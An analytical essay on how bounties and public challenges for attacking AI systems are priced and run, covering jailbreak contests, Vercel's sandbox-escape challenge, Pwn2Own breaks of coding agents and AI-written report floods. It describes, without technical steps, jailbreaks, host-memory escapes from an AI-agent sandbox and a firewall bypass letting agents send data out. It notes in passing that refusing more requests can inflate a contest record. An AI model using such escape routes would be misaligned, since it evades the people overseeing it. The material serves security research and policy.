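Ordinary software bounties can pay much more than AI attack challenges. Microsoft paid 344 researchers $17 million in a year (Microsoft, 2025). The web hosting company Vercel paid $1 million for 20 ways to bypass its web firewall, which blocks hostile traffic.

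| Programme | Paid | Divided among | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMail-Inject, first round | $10,000 | 621 participants | $16 |
| Gray Swan's 2026 competition | $40,000 | 464 entrants | $86 |
| Anthropic's public demo | $55,000 | 339 participants | $162 |
| Vercel's firewall bounty | $1 million | 116 researchers | about $8,600 |
| Microsoft's bounties, one year | $17 million | 344 paid researchers | about $49,400 |

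Microsoft's average payout overstates what the average participant earned, because it excludes everyone who tried and earned nothing. The four winners of Anthropic's demo averaged $13,750, a figure that also excludes people who won nothing. Averages also don't show how unevenly people take part. If the prize money in Gray Swan's competition had been divided in proportion to activity, the 50 most active entrants would have received about $700 each and everyone else about $12.

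Public attack challenges pay little on average, so most people who enter them must have other motives or overestimate their chances. Some experts take part for fun, but a large turnout is weak evidence of professional effort, because low pay deters the people whose time is worth most.

Attackers can also gain by selling an attack elsewhere or delaying their report. Vercel says that it set its firewall reward at $50,000 per technique partly to draw researchers away from black-market sales. When OpenAI doubled its prize for a universal biology jailbreak in July 2026, someone who had found one in April could have gained $25,000 by waiting to report it, provided that it still worked. OpenAI reduced this incentive to wait when it raised its rewards for security flaws in November. Pogorelec reports that the company applied the new rates to reports still awaiting payment and paid the difference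 on bounties from the previous 30 days.

### Single prizes and leaderboards

A single prize for the first success becomes less attractive as more people enter. Suppose *n* equally skilled people compete for it and each has a chance *s* of finding an attack. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*. Since they are equally likely to be first, each can expect to win

*P* × [1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*] / *n*.

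If the prize is $10,000 and each entrant has a 20% chance of succeeding, a lone entrant can expect $2,000, which pays for 16 hours of work at $125 an hour. With ten entrants, each can expect about $890, or seven hours' pay. With a hundred, each can expect $100, or 48 minutes' pay.

However many people enter, their combined expected winnings can't exceed $10,000, which would pay for at most 80 hours of expert work. At the same rate, Anthropic's $55,000 could have paid for 440 of the 3,700 hours in its demo. A large crowd may even make a difficult attack less likely to be found, because each expert has less reason to spend a month looking for it.

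Paying for every distinct flaw largely avoids this dilution, but people who find the same flaw still compete. Stanford University pays only for the first report of a flaw in its systems and nothing for time spent. This encourages researchers to report quickly, which helps the defender, but it also encourages them to look for easy flaws and stop investigating early. Vercel's rules for its 2026 sandbox challenge encouraged deeper investigation by tying the reward to the greatest harm a researcher could demonstrate.

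A leaderboard's scoring rules affect which attacks people work on. Gray Swan's 2025 challenge ranked people by their number of unique breaks and then by speed, so reusing one method on many easy targets could be a better use of time than working on the hardest one. The prize for brevity in Nasr and colleagues' competition likewise rewarded people for polishing attacks that already worked. Parker and colleagues used a better rule. They split the points for a fault among the teams that found it, which rewarded teams for looking where others hadn't.

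### Secrecy, legal risk and account bans

A confidentiality agreement stops researchers from publishing what they found, which is one of their main rewards. The team that broke SDMI's watermarks gave up its share of the prize so that it could publish. Secrecy affects who enters a challenge as well as what the public learns from it, because an academic may need papers more than money, while a professional tester may be happy to take the money and keep quiet.

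OpenAI's biology bounty has strict rules. Approved participants are bound to secrecy, and to win the bounty for GPT-5.5 they had to get answers to all five questions. Someone who got four would have learned something important about the safeguards, but would not have won and could not have told anyone outside the programme. The secrecy is as justified as in Anthropic's bounty, but it means outsiders can't take participants' silence as a sign that nobody found anything.

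Legal risk discourages reporting as well. J.D. Abolins, another commenter on Schneier's post, pointed out that anyone who claims a bounty reveals to the company that they have been looking for its flaws. That is a risk for people who broke the terms of service while looking. The security company Sophos says it runs its own bounty partly to offer safe harbour, a promise not to pursue researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules. Sophos argues that products become secure faster when researchers have this protection.

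Account bans create a similar problem. UK AISI ran its automated attack from accounts exempt from bans. An independent researcher without an exemption would have to stop early or keep opening new accounts, probably against the rules. A criminal would open new accounts regardless of the rules. Bans make sense as a defence, but applying them to researchers mostly stops people who would have reported what they found.

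### How OpenAI prices different failures

The size of a reward also affects which kinds of failure people look for. In 2023 OpenAI left model safety out of its bounty programme. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company's reason, that such issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". This is a fair description of most jailbreaks, because blocking one wording often leaves many others that work, whereas a programmer can usually correct a faulty line of code.

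The OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty of March 2026 partly changed this by accepting safety and abuse problems that don't qualify as security flaws. According to Quinn, it pays up to $7,500, while the maximum for a security flaw was then $100,000. A researcher who could look for either would have a strong reason to choose security. Biology is the exception, because OpenAI offers $50,000 for a jailbreak there.

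In November OpenAI increased its security rewards again. The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws rose more than fourfold on average, Pogorelec reports, and an ordinary critical flaw in a core product can now earn a base reward of $30,000. The top base reward stayed at $100,000, and bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. OpenAI pays more for a well-written report with a reliable demonstration because that helps engineers fix the flaw. It also gives larger bonuses to returning researchers and plans short campaigns, with separate funds, for testing new features. The campaigns seem especially sensible because outsiders have had the least time to examine new features.

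### What defenders gain from their own rules

An organiser pays when somebody wins and can advertise when nobody does. If an unbroken record is worth *A* in publicity, and *b* is the chance that someone wins the prize *P*, the organiser's expected gain is

(1 − *b*) × *A* − *b* × *P*.

Anything that lowers *b* improves this figure. An organiser can lower *b* by making the product more secure, but narrowing the win condition is far easier. Even an honest organiser can end up with narrow rules, because each exclusion can have a sensible reason, such as keeping the grading simple or avoiding payments for harmless tricks. Each exclusion still makes a clean record more likely.

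Short contests have the same effect. At Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest in May 2026, Stephen Fewer of the security company Rapid7 couldn't break into Microsoft SharePoint within the time limit on the second day, but a different team broke into it on the third, according to Security Point Break (2026). If the contest had ended a day earlier, it would have produced no successful attack on SharePoint.

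An organiser can also make a system refuse more requests, and a contest that counts only breaks does not penalise this. Anthropic published the high refusal rate of the prototype that survived its private bounty, but an organiser who wanted only a good headline could omit such a figure.

Publicity that a system hasn't been hacked can also go out of date quickly. In October 2026, someone offered bitcoin to anyone who could break into an unpatched web server, to test claims that AI makes such attacks easy. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Bitcoin reward offered to anyone who could break into an unpatched server* now reports that a hacker got in and claimed the reward, but the article's web address still describes the server as unhacked.

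Companies still get security benefits from inviting attacks. Microsoft says that the researchers it paid helped it find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in a year. Challenges against AI models also produce attack data that developers can use for training. Researchers who have a private way to report a flaw, and a reason to use it, give the company time to fix the flaw before criminals learn of it. A company can even get good publicity when attackers succeed, as Vercel did.

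### Vercel's million-dollar challenge

From 18 August to 1 September 2026, Vercel (2026) offered up to $1 million in total to anyone who could get past either of two barriers in Vercel Sandbox, which runs the unchecked code that AI agents often write. The first barrier is a small virtual machine, a simulated computer meant to keep the code away from the real machine (the host) and from other customers. The second is a firewall on the host that limits where the code can send data.

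Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, told The Stack that he also wanted to learn what the most advanced AI models could do against real safeguards. Before the challenge, the company's chief technology officer had tested the sandbox with an openly available model that had no safeguards, and the model hadn't escaped.

Vercel capped each reward at $50,000, so researchers would have needed at least 20 top-rated reports to win the full advertised sum. Vercel judged the reports itself and didn't pay for flaws that researchers had only inferred from reading code. It also excluded escapes that were still inside the virtual machine. This exclusion was reasonable because Vercel had never relied on the inner layer for security and had said so in advance.

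In the challenge, Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found a serious flaw that let code in the sandbox read parts of the host's memory. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that he demonstrated this on Vercel's live service. On his own machines, which he had set up to match Vercel's, he could also crash the host and take full control of it. Vercel said that none of the reports it received demonstrated access to customers' data.

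Antipov (2026) reports in *Из гостевой VM прямо в root* that Vercel paid the full $50,000, but cautions that the size of the payment doesn't prove access to customers' data. Yibelo says in *PwnEscape* that his team found the underlying flaw within three days and that this was the only critical finding in Vercel's final count. At $125 an hour, the prize would pay for ten weeks of one person's work, so it was large enough for a professional.

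The flaw was in the networking code of Linux, the host's operating system, not in Vercel's own software. Almost every large cloud company relies on that code to keep customers apart. Its maintainers rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and Linux now includes a fix. Vercel also warned other affected providers. Many companies therefore benefited from a reward that only Vercel paid. A criminal might well have offered more for the same flaw.

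Earlier tests had been more reassuring. In a September experiment that Antipov describes, an AI agent escaped from other virtual machines but couldn't complete an escape from Firecracker, the type Vercel uses. Yibelo's team also used AI, with GPT-5.6 Sol doing much of the analysis, but people chose what to investigate and checked the results. The team looked at the host's whole operating system instead of concentrating on the virtual machine. This is another case in which a barrier that had survived one set of attackers failed when others looked somewhere else.

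Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) called the result "the outcome a bounty is supposed to produce" and praised Rauch for confirming it publicly. That seems right, but the challenge didn't leave the sandbox free of serious flaws. On 12 October, six weeks after it closed, the security start-up AIR announced a way for an agent to send data past the sandbox's firewall. According to Smalley's *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (2026), the flaw appeared to be old, and Vercel had told AIR that it needed time to work out a fix. Vercel's rules had specifically invited attacks that got data past the firewall. If the flaw was as old as it seemed, a two-week challenge with a million-dollar fund had failed to get it fixed.

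### AI coding tools at Pwn2Own Berlin

Pwn2Own is a long-running contest in which researchers demonstrate attacks live, against a time limit. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), part of the security company TrendAI, runs it. The targets at the Berlin event from 14 to 16 May 2026 included Codex and Claude Code, OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents. Winning there meant exploiting a flaw in the program around the model rather than persuading the model to answer a forbidden question.

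The table combines ZDI's published results for the first day (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*) and the third day (also by Childs).

| Target | Day | Team | Result | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 1 | Viettel Cyber Security | Failed within the time limit | None |
| Codex | 1 | Compass Security | Succeeded | $40,000 |
| Codex | 1 | Doyensec | Worked, but OpenAI already knew of the flaw | $10,000 |
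| Codex | 3 | Ikotas Labs | Succeeded | $20,000 |
| Claude Code | 1 | Viettel Cyber Security | Worked, but Anthropic already knew of the flaw | $20,000 |
| Claude Code | 3 | Compass Security | Worked, but used the same flaw as an earlier attempt | $20,000 |
| Claude Code | 3 | Out Of Bounds | Worked, but someone had already disclosed the flaw | $20,000 |

Security Point Break counts three breaks of Codex by three different routes over the whole event.

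All three attacks on Claude Code worked, even though none of its rows in the table shows a clean win. The table therefore doesn't show that Claude Code held up better than the other products. The attacks used flaws the developer already knew about, but such flaws can still harm users until the developer fixes them. The contest scores new discoveries differently from known flaws, which is fair for dividing prizes but makes the results a poor measure of which product is safer.

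On the first day, researchers also broke other AI software, including LiteLLM, which connects programs to different models; LM Studio, which runs models on a personal computer; and Chroma, a database for AI applications. An attempt on Oracle's Autonomous AI Database did not succeed within the time limit. Over the three days, ZDI paid $1,298,250 for 47 previously unknown flaws across all kinds of software, an average of about $27,600 each.

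Of the 22 entries on the first day of Pwn2Own, researchers withdrew three, and 16 of the other 19 worked. That is a success rate of 84%, compared with four winners among 339 participants in Anthropic's demo. Wiz's *Zero‑Days in the Age of AI* reports a similar rate, 85%, at a 2025 contest on cloud software. Much of the difference from Anthropic's demo arises because people prepare for these contests in advance and have little reason to appear on stage without a working attack, whereas Anthropic's participants searched for attacks during the demo. A success rate at Pwn2Own therefore measures how reliably finished attacks work and shows little about how hard they were to find.

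The payment rules reduce the winner-takes-all problem. The first team to break Codex earned $40,000 and a later one $20,000, so a second discovery was still worth making. Teams whose flaw was already known also received something. This makes the return on months of preparation less uncertain, which should attract more professionals for the same total budget.

### The flood of AI-written reports

Bounties have always attracted poor reports. Sophos has paid for 1,343 of the 7,091 reports it has received since 2017, or 19%, and Vercel accepted 38 of the 156 in its firewall programme, or 24%. Staff have to read the rest too. AI has made this worse because a plausible report now takes almost no effort to write.

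A bounty scheme can be profitable for someone who sends mostly bad reports and still be a large loss for the company. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an AI tool can produce a report for $1 and one report in 500 earns a $1,000 bounty. The sender then spends $500 to earn $1,000. If engineers need half an hour to reject each bad report, at $100 an hour, the company spends about $25,000 to find a flaw it values at $1,000.

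Hale (2026) reported in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software code, split its bounty into public and private schemes in July 2026. Google went further about two months later, according to Martin (2026) in *Google stopped paying for tails*. It stopped accepting reports about product flaws through its open-source bounty because it was receiving more automated submissions, most of them invalid. Google plans to give an update in early 2027.

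Private schemes seem to get better reports than public ones. When Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, ran its bounty by invitation, it rewarded 292 of 430 reports, or 68%. Sophos and Vercel had different products and rules, so invitation alone may not explain the gap. Cloudflare's most successful participant earned $54,800, about a quarter of all the money paid. A company that invites only people with a track record will probably keep most of the good reports it already gets, but it will miss unknown people with new ideas, who are the main reason to open a challenge to the public.

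Banning AI would be the wrong response, since Yibelo's team relied on it for the most important finding in Vercel's challenge. The team checked its results on real machines before reporting them, which senders of automated reports often don't do. Vercel requires a live demonstration, which makes the sender do this checking. Jailbreak contests can screen submissions more easily because an automatic grader can reject most of the bad ones. But a grader that wrongly passed one bad answer in a thousand would produce a thousand false wins from a million automated attempts, so people would still have to check the winners.

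### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to pay for effort. For $50,000, slightly less than Anthropic paid out in its demo, a company could hire ten experts for a week each at $125 an hour. Guaranteed pay might attract experts who ignore contests, and readers of the result would know who had tried and for how long. Even if all ten failed, the next expert could still have up to about a 26% chance of success. Hired testers may also make less effort, and the company would be choosing its own critics, so a flat fee works best with a bonus for each flaw found and with someone else choosing the testers.

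Organisers can also reward useful work that doesn't end in a break by paying for the best critique. Schneier's company did this with Twofish, and the approach would suit AI defences well. A researcher who found that a filter becomes unreliable in long conversations, but ran out of time to exploit it, could submit that analysis and win. Because someone always wins, the organiser can't advertise an unclaimed prize. Judging is harder, though, because experts may disagree about which critique is best, whereas they can all see whether a secret file has leaked.

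Publishing every attempt would let outsiders count the distinct ideas and see whether anyone skilled took part. Doing so would have settled most of the doubts about the 6,000 emails in hackmyclaw. In a challenge about biological weapons, publishing every attempt would be reckless, and even failed attacks can be dangerous because some may work on another company's model. A safer version would give the full record to a body such as UK AISI and publish only the rules, the number of attempts and a description of each kind of failure.

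Organisers can commit in advance to publishing the results. Before its challenge, Vercel promised to publish what researchers had broken, who had found it and what it had fixed, whatever the outcome, according to IT Brief New Zealand. It did publish its findings. An organiser that intends to be honest gives up almost nothing by making such a promise, and the promise makes an embarrassing result much harder to hide.

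Of these remedies, protecting good-faith researchers probably does the most good for the effort it takes. A company can promise in writing not to sue researchers who follow its rules or close their accounts for setting off filters. Criminals could try to hide behind such a promise, so it makes sense to require registration and set limits. Stanford, for instance, tells testers to stop and report at once if they come across confidential data. The promise binds only the company that makes it, so a prosecutor or a third party whose data was involved could still take action against a researcher.

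Outsiders could also set the rules. At Pwn2Own, ZDI ran the contest and published the failed attempts alongside the successes, which gave OpenAI and Anthropic less control over how the results were reported than they have in their own bounties. But independent organisers have interests too. A security company gains attention when contestants break products, and Gray Swan is paid by the developers whose models it tests. It would be fairer for the developer and a group of experienced attackers to agree on the win condition before the start, with a third party to settle disputes. They could also require the system to handle ordinary requests during the contest, so that a developer couldn't win by making it refuse everything.
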